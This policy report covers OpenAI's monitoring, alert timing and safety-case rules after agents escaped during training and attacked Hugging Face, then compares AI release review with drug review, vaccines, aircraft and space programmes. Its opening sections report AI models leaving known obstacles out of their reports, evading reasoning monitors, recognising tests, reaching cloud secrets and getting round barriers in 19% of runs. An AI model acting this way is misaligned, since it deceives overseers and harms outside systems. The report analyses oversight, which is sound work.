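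OpenAI planned to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. According to the system card, as described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users, a fault similar to one that had contributed to GPT-6.1's failure. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found the model had become easier to jailbreak and partly corrected this before release.

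The extra two months therefore seem to have only brought alignment back to roughly its earlier level. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores may even mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model is more dangerous when it misbehaves and its test results are more likely to mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

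OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the company had expected. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use, so the tests were still informative for comparing models. OpenAI needs its tests to be at least that informative because it uses signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning to help decide whether a run should continue.

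### What the new safeguards require

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes further layers in which AI agents investigate before people respond.

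OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, but says the amount varies considerably between tasks. At 20%, ten days of work would take 12 on a fixed set of chips that only ran monitored models. The slowdown for a whole project depends on how much of it consists of such work.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour. Once someone decides to stop it, a system called Control Room cuts the model off within 35 seconds. A faster Control Room would change little, because nearly all of the hour is spent detecting the problem and working out what it means.

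An hour is much better than the eight days that the Hugging Face attack went undetected. It still gives agents some time to act, as more than 50 of them found the main message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. If Control Room breaks down, it also fails safely by blocking all requests to frontier research models until it works again, so a fault in the safety system now stops research too.

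OpenAI tested its monitoring by replaying the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI had already studied the incident closely. The September incident was a better test because nobody knew about it beforehand. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, catching one incident doesn't show how many others the monitors miss.

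The most ambitious change concerns safety cases for training runs, for which OpenAI published guidelines in September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the requirements. Developers should have people and AI agents check the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and set limits on how often a model may recognise tests before the run must stop. They should also use checkpoints of the model to attack their own test environments and find weaknesses, and store records where agents can't alter them.

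The guidelines also call for people to write down their objections in advance, and for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes. He also wants OpenAI to count a blocked attempt at misconduct as an incident. He thinks a company that followed every guideline would be far ahead of current practice but still lack a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

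These safety cases apply only to reinforcement learning. Under the wider system that OpenAI described on 18 November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI relies mainly on containment during research, and more on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers. IT之家 notes that the company expects the extra requirements to slow its releases. OpenAI did not set a minimum length for any stage.

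The figures for computing costs, alert times and shutdowns all come from OpenAI. METR may provide the first outside check. It has agreed to run two assessments of alignment and monitoring that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

### The argument over pace

The incidents strengthened calls for slower development, including from people who run the companies. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for external evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". One of his concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and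 less human involvement. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write a paper that month warning that this might be close and urging governments to find out quickly what was happening inside the laboratories.

In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Zuckerberg's example supports the view that a company can act alone when it finds a problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The July incident is a counterexample, because OpenAI had warnings for weeks but did not recognise how serious they were. A company can delay a model only over dangers it notices, and the outsiders whose systems its models attack have no say in how thoroughly it looks for those dangers.

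A company that stops alone also loses ground to its rivals. This is the problem that race models describe, and OpenAI says its own pauses had this effect. At the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require every company to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability, so that careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. They also want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, at least until safety methods improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if it far exceeded what they could understand. They do not specify who would enforce the limits.

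It would also need a reliable way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. A score of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from its internal code. Pachocki concedes that scores are also hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity alone even if it had become much more dangerous through reinforcement learning, the stage at which agents learned the habits behind the July attack.

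The main strategic objection to a pause is competition with China. Trump has said that he does not want regulation to weaken the American lead, and a slowdown that bound only American companies could do so. OpenAI's answer is to seek international agreement on how to decide when development should slow or stop, but the company gives no reason to expect China to agree soon. A lead is also worth less if the laboratories are insecure. OpenAI's agents reached cloud secrets inside its own network, and a foreign government might do the same with its own agents. The 11-day halt in September was also short compared with the few months that often separate leading American companies. Whether a year-long pause would be wise is still unclear, since a rival could catch up in that time.

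Antitrust law makes coordination harder because courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to hold back their products, even for a good reason. To avoid this problem, Mowshowitz suggested in September that Anthropic not release a more powerful model until the end of the year, without announcing or promising anything, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or someone else caught up. Silence would reduce the legal risk, but rivals would not know that they could safely slow down. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November would have ended the arrangement. Mowshowitz also argues that companies face no antitrust problem when they act in response to a law or a lawsuit, which is a reason to put shared limits into legislation. Amodei has since proposed laws on the pace of frontier development. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, which would also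 have to comply with antitrust law.

Other critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves for long. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should first guarantee that its training won't interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would tolerate some damage if the company could and did pay for all of it, but not damage without a clear upper limit. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders have approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

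The dispute over outside evaluators shows how a company can deliver less than it voluntarily promised. In September, Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. When the company announced the programme in November, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access was very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to widen the programme.

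## What drug and vaccine review shows about deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs against fixed deadlines since the early 1990s, and researchers can look up which of those drugs later proved dangerous. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models. The FDA approves far more drugs as a deadline approaches. Researchers still dispute whether drugs approved just before a deadline are less safe, though more of the evidence suggests that they are.

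### The user-fee deadlines

A company typically tests a new drug on people for five to ten years before applying to sell it. The application can run to 100,000 pages, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). FDA staff check the evidence, sometimes consult a committee of outside experts, and settle the wording of the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers.

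The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted review deadlines, which it aims to meet for nine drugs in ten. Standard reviews had a deadline of 12 months, cut to ten after 1997. Priority reviews, for especially important drugs, had a deadline of six months. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

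A drug doesn't go on sale automatically when the FDA misses a deadline. But missing too many could cost the agency fees that pay for its staff, and once a deadline has passed, the agency has less reason to hurry that drug than one whose deadline is still ahead. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines the dates of 1,034 approvals since 1950 for this effect. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold from its sixth-month level. Before the deadlines existed, approvals were less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

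### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, the first major study of how drugs approved shortly before a deadline fared. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new black-box warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and cases in which the manufacturer stopped selling a dosage form.

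An odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds of an event are twice the other's, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the study's odds ratio was 5.5 for withdrawal, 4.4 for a new black-box warning and 3.3 for a discontinued dosage form. These estimates were very imprecise because serious problems are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

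The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The share in Carpenter's data was under a third. The two sides may have been counting different deadlines, since a company that resubmits a rejected application starts a new review with its own deadline.

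Carpenter conceded in July 2008 that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

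The association remained after the correction, but it was weaker. The new percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 3.4 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 7.9. These counts are so small that disputes over a few records could change the result. If the FDA had actually approved three of those 13 drugs outside the two-month window, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

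The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved near a deadline, it found odds ratios of 3.27 for black-box warnings and 6.92 for withdrawals, again with wide margins of error. The FDA also issued more safety alerts about these drugs, but the difference in discontinued dosage forms was no longer significant. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers cut short the last stage of their work, when they consult outside experts and write the label. FDA staff had complained of rushed labels in a 2003 government survey. The agency also consulted advisory committees less often after the deadlines came in, although there was weaker evidence of a drop specific to last-minute approvals.

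Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had replied to the first study, disputed the second with two colleagues. Their paper, *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli), objected that the second study left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. When they used corrected data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

The most plausible alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers may finish an easy application early but need until the deadline for a drug with a worrying side effect. The drug's own risks would then explain both the delay and the later safety problem, and an extra month of review might change nothing. Some risks are visible from the start. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that drugs approved with a boxed warning were nearly four times as likely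 to get another one later.

That figure comes from Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They found that most other easily counted facts in an application did not predict later safety problems. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid these problems with the data they have. If so, more reading time would not help. But a careful reviewer may notice things that are hard to count, such as an odd pattern in a few patients, so the study does not rule out that haste matters.

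### Newer studies of approval timing

A separate team led by Nicholas Downing followed 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% had at least one safety event after approval, and that the rate was significantly higher for drugs approved near a deadline. Most of the 123 events were new boxed warnings or safety notices, and only three were withdrawals. Downing's team also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events than the rest, so a short review is not a bad sign in itself. It may just mean that the drug was easy to evaluate.

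Cohen and colleagues studied hurry in drug review without relying on official deadlines. About 15% of American approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before Thanksgiving. In Asia they rose before the Lunar New Year, which suggests that reviewers everywhere try to finish pending work before a break. In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved that year.

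Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and adjusting for market size made no difference. American drugs due for a decision in December, based on their application date, did not have more adverse effects, so companies were probably not timing risky applications to get a lax review. This is the best evidence so far that haste itself does some harm, but it depends on voluntary reports, which miss many cases and often can't establish that a drug caused the illness.

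Cohen's team estimates that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, assuming that the drugs caused the extra reported deaths. The estimate leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, as do the studies of official deadlines. Even if reviewers make more mistakes in the last weeks before a deadline, the deadlines may have prevented more deaths than they caused, because they shortened reviews by many months.

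### Evidence that comes after approval

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company first shows that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug this may be how much tumours shrink. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than one in ten new drugs since 1992 had used this route.

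The programme's record looks better or worse depending on the measure. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* defends it, reporting that the FDA confirmed a benefit in the vast majority of cases, after a median of 3.2 years, and that only three approvals were delinquent. But in 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Checking trials against their original completion dates is probably a stricter test than counting delinquent approvals.

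Full approval also doesn't always mean that patients live longer or better. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, but only 43% had shown a benefit to survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Some conversions relied on another surrogate endpoint.

Removing a drug from the market after it fails a trial can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, yet the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal.

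In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA must also set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and they break the law if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. Congress also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. These changes address the main weakness of the old system, which was that a company already earning money from a drug had little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales.

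### The COVID-19 vaccine schedule

The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public within a year after scientists identified the virus, whereas most vaccines take many years to develop. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first that the FDA authorised, shows how the time was spent.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| April | The first human trial begins, with several candidate vaccines |
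| 22 July | The US government orders 100 million doses |
| 27 July | The large trial of the chosen vaccine begins |
| 6 October | The FDA publishes its requirement for two months of follow-up |
| 18 November | The companies report 95% efficacy |
| 20 November | They apply for emergency authorisation |
| 10 December | Outside advisers discuss the data in public and vote |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine |
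| 23 August 2021 | The FDA grants full approval |

Vaccine companies normally finish one stage of development before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020 they overlapped the stages, combining early trials with later ones and building up manufacturing before they knew whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked. The US government shared the risk by funding several developers and placing large orders in advance. Some of the money was wasted. Merck, for example, abandoned both its candidates in January 2021 after weak early results.

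The large trial still went ahead, with about 43,000 people receiving either the vaccine or a placebo. The main analysis depended on how many participants fell ill, so the trial produced results quickly because the virus was spreading fast. By mid-November there were 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. The same number of cases might have taken far longer to appear if the virus had been spreading more slowly.

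The FDA also required a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. This rule made authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and the New York Times reported that the White House had tried to block it. The FDA published it anyway. The agency kept the trial, the follow-up and the public meeting even though more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 when it authorised the vaccine.

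### Side effects too rare for a trial

In a trial of 40,000 people, about 20,000 get the vaccine. If it seriously harms one person in 100,000, the expected number of cases is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is

*1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%*

One case would prove little, because unvaccinated people fall ill too, and the chance of two or more cases is under 2%. If none of the 20,000 people in a trial fall ill, researchers can conclude only that the rate is probably below about one in 6,700, by the rule of three. They would need to vaccinate about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A longer trial wouldn't have helped, because a harm that appears within weeks will not show up more often if the same 20,000 people are followed for a year.

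During the trial of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, one vaccinated man had a rare blood clot combined with a low platelet count, and investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible. By 13 April 2021, more than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, and six of them, all women, had developed similar clots. That was enough cases to reveal a pattern, and US agencies recommended a pause that day.

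Inflammation of the heart muscle after the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines was more common but mainly affected young men and teenage boys. Matthew Oster and colleagues (2022) counted about 71 reports per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine in boys aged 12 to 15. Pfizer's trial in that age group vaccinated about 1,100 children, roughly half of them boys, so at that rate it would have been expected to find about 0.04 cases. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, once these vaccines were in wide use.

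### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FDA approves a particular substance at stated doses, and the company must return to the agency before making an important change, so evidence about the same drug accumulates for years. In Downing's study, the median time to a first safety event was 4.2 years. An AI developer may replace its flagship model after two months and change the model's tools or standing instructions before then. To find problems that take years to emerge, developers would have to trace them across a series of models, so they need to keep records that let them compare one model with the next.

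Vaccine trials also have a clear endpoint. Companies agree in advance what counts as an infection, and a laboratory test can confirm it. AI evaluators seldom have such a clear endpoint. A hacking benchmark is closer to a surrogate endpoint, and the cancer drugs show that a promising surrogate result is often followed by no proven benefit to patients. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring tumours. However, AI evaluators can run a model a million times without recruiting volunteers, so they can find rare failures more easily, provided that their tests resemble real use.

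A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline, whereas the proposed 30-day review of AI models would generally let a developer go ahead once the time ran out. The government's AI reviewers would also have to fit much more work into their deadline, because they would probably have to run at least some of their own tests, while drug reviewers assess trials that are already finished.

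We therefore can't use the odds ratios from drug review to estimate how much riskier a hurried AI release would be. But government AI reviewers would probably also make many of their decisions just before the deadline, especially if they were short of staff. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving drugs approved in a rush a second review before they go on sale. An AI agency could do the same for models it clears in the final days, if the law let it hold them back. It could also publish the date of each decision so researchers could later compare the results.

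Monitoring after release is in some ways better for AI than for drugs, because a developer that hosts its own model can watch its use directly, while drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report problems. But people who misuse a model have reason to hide what happened, unlike patients. Legal powers also don't guarantee faster detection. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, in a study of 560 drugs, a 2007 law giving the FDA stronger powers did not change the overall time to a first safety action, although some actions came earlier.

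Like vaccine developers, AI developers can save time by risking money early. They can reserve computing power, build safeguards and prepare evaluators before they know whether a model will pass its tests. They can't treat early use of the model itself the same way. Vaccine volunteers knew there were risks and agreed to take part, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation.

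The reform of accelerated approval suggests that if a developer releases a model on preliminary evidence and promises a longer study, that study should already be running, with a completion date and a penalty for delay. The study would also have to finish while people were still using the model. For a model with a two-month life, it could not take anything close to the 3.2 years that drug companies typically needed.

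## What aircraft, space and weapons programmes show about building before testing is complete

Drug companies finish their main trials before they sell a drug, but makers of aircraft, rockets and weapons often start building, and sometimes flying, while tests are still under way. This has saved some programmes years of work and led to large repair bills or fatal accidents in others. The cases below were chosen because they are well documented, several of them because people died and officials investigated. They show how building early can help or do harm, but not how often either happens.

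### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, which was selling a new fuel-efficient jet. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an analyst's estimate that a new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for putting new engines on the existing 737. Boeing chose the new engines, but their larger size and different position made the plane less stable in some conditions, so it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane.

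Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. In 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million.

This aim affected both the design and what Boeing disclosed. Managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have required simulator training. In June 2013, staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA within the company agreed to the plan.

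Boeing had already received a warning in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating wrongly in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing gave this result to the FAA, airlines or other pilots, though no rule required it to. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours it got the FAA's approval to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, but the officials who approved this did not know about the redesign. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

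The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing managers kept a countdown clock for the schedule in a conference room. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from tests of whether changes to the plane's electronics had broken existing functions. The committee does not show that those hours would have exposed the danger of MCAS. The alarming simulator result came more than four years before certification, so Boeing had enough time to act on it. Cost and schedule did more harm by influencing what the company built and what it told others.

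AI developers have a similar incentive to describe a new model as a small change, because doing so could help the model avoid outside evaluation under the European code or review under the proposed American law. Someone other than the developer should probably check those descriptions.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found no violations. If they were right, the certification process checked for the wrong things. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes failures by others, including a crew that did not record how they had regained control of the first plane the day before it crashed.

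After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came before the software was ready. Withdrawing a product in wide use is expensive and embarrassing, so the people in charge are tempted to keep it in use while they wait for a repair.

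### Challenger and the launch schedule

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a programme that tried to fly more often than its resources allowed. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986, and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Its two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Spare parts were so scarce that, of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed, technicians took 45 from other shuttles.

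The pace also left too little time to learn from each flight. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found erosion in one of the O-rings. AI evaluators can face a similar problem when a new model arrives before they have finished analysing the last one.

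The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but the company's managers reversed the recommendation. According to the Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' continued objections or the recent trouble with the O-rings. The Commission also noted with surprise that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the day before the launch.

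The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers first saw O-ring damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when launches were still infrequent. They studied it, concluded that the seals had enough margin, and accepted the risk. When later flights brought more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules and thought they understood the risk, rather than knowingly endangering lives to keep to a schedule.

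AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) reports that after a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that a primary O-ring had failed and its backup had eroded. NASA imposed a formal constraint on later launches, then regularly waived it. Vaughan saw the waivers as an ordinary procedure for a problem that engineers believed was under control, though the waivers can look like a schedule overriding safety.

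If overload was the main cause, fewer launches would have made the accident less likely. If Vaughan is right, a slower programme could have made the same mistake, because engineers began to accept the damage when they had plenty of time between flights. Both explanations could be true, since people in a hurry have more reason to accept a familiar fault. But Vaughan's explanation suggests that extra time helps most when someone uses it to compare current results with the original standard.

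This is a risk for AI developers, who often compare a new model with the previous one. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on the office test with barriers, but it still tried to get round the barriers in 19% of runs, a rate most employers would not accept from a person. A developer that sets an absolute limit before testing can see whether a model is acceptable as well as whether it has improved.

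### NASA's cheaper missions

In 1992 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, began to replace a few large, expensive missions with many small ones. He called the approach "faster, better, cheaper". In a 2001 book, Howard McCurdy counted 16 such missions launched or planned in the 1990s, including five to Mars. Six failed, four of them in 1999. The other ten succeeded, and all 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn.

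Reviewers disagreed about whether this was a good record, partly because they counted different things. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reports that Goldin told senators NASA had launched 146 payloads worth $18 billion in eight years and lost only ten. That is a success rate of 93% across everything NASA launched. For missions that pushed the limits of the new approach, a NASA review team found a success rate of about two in three, according to Spaceflight Now. This is close to McCurdy's ten in 16.

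Whether the approach was worthwhile also depends on NASA's goals, not just the success rate. If NASA mainly wanted many small studies, losing a third of its cheap spacecraft could be a good bargain. But ten small successes might not be a substitute if it needed a particular measurement that only one large spacecraft could make.

Reviewers also disagreed about how far the approach itself was to blame. NASA had lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because one team used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Tony Spear, who had led the successful Mars Pathfinder mission, wrote in a report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2000) that "failing due to mistakes is not tolerable", but he still supported cheaper missions if managers ran them properly. Warwick of Flight International reported that an independent team studying the Mars failures took a similar view but also found that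 flaws in the approach had overloaded managers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, two of the Mars missions ran into trouble because NASA had fixed their schedules, budgets, scientific goals and launch vehicles without enough margin. Managers could respond to problems only by taking more risk. Together the two missions cost less than Pathfinder had. Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001) reports that NASA's inspector general found no written policy on the approach. Project managers therefore had little guidance on how much risk was too much. Goldin admitted that he had pushed too hard.

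The loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 shows that engineers can also learn too little from an inexpensive failure. The lander's software probably registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early. A ground test could have revealed this fault, but the sensors were miswired, and engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. The lander also sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify only the most probable cause. An AI developer takes the same risk if it repairs a safeguard and releases the model without retesting.

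### The F-35 and the cost of repairs

The Pentagon began buying the F-35 fighter jet from Lockheed Martin in 2007, long before testing was complete. Producing a system while still developing and testing it is called concurrency. Concurrency can put equipment into use years earlier, but if a test reveals a fault, the manufacturer may have to repair every aircraft it has already built.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected from early on. One of its officials told lawmakers in 2006 that the services "should fly before they buy", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

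In 2013 the GAO published the programme's estimates that these repairs, known as retrofits, would cost about $900 million for aircraft from the first four annual purchases and about $827 million for those from the next six. The total was about 3% of the $57.8 billion that the Pentagon then planned to spend on 289 aircraft before development flight tests ended, although the retrofit and purchase figures may not cover exactly the same aircraft. That could be a reasonable price for getting new jets sooner, since the services would otherwise have had to keep older ones flying.

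However, the retrofit estimates left out other costs. *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, published by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the programme's approach, discusses 108 early Air Force jets that might never get the upgrades needed for combat. In 2022 the GAO warned that the Pentagon was on course to buy about a third of its planned F-35s before deciding whether the design was ready for full production. That decision had been delayed mainly by problems with a simulator needed for crucial tests, and the Pentagon planned to buy up to 152 aircraft a year in the meantime. It approved full production in March 2024.

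A later upgrade had similar problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that new jets went straight into storage while testing continued in 2024. The Pentagon stopped accepting deliveries for a year, then began taking jets with reduced software in July 2024. Defense One (2025) reports that Lockheed planned to deliver combat-capable versions in 2026, three years late.

AI models that run on a developer's own servers are much easier to retrofit, as OpenAI showed when it quickly replaced a GPT-4o update that flattered users. But even a hosted model can become hard to withdraw, because customers build products around it and the developer comes to depend on the income.

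### SpaceX and the case for prototypes

SpaceX offers the strongest argument for building early. Between December 2020 and March 2021 it flew four Starship spacecraft prototypes to a height of about ten kilometres or more, and all four exploded, one of them several minutes after landing. The fifth landed intact in May 2021, less than five months after the first attempt. After each flight, SpaceX had the next prototype ready, with changes, within weeks.

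SpaceX had used a similar method to learn to land the boosters of its Falcon 9 rocket. It practised on boosters that had already sent their cargo towards orbit. Other companies let such boosters fall into the sea, so SpaceX lost little when a landing failed. It first succeeded in December 2015.

The GAO's own work supports this way of developing products. Its *Leading Practices* (2023) describes how leading companies bring products that combine hardware and software to market quickly by repeating cycles of design, simulation, testing and user feedback. Engineers, manufacturers and other participants can see new test results in a shared digital record. The companies aim first for a "minimum viable product", which has only the functions users need most, and then improve it. The GAO later found that American military departments had not consistently adopted these practices.

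This praise for iterative development is consistent with the criticism of the F-35. The companies use test results to change a design before large-scale production. The Pentagon ordered hundreds of F-35s while the design was still being tested, so each flaw that testing revealed had to be repaired in many jets. The GAO's findings are weaker as evidence of how often iterative development succeeds, because it studied leading companies and left out firms that worked the same way and failed.

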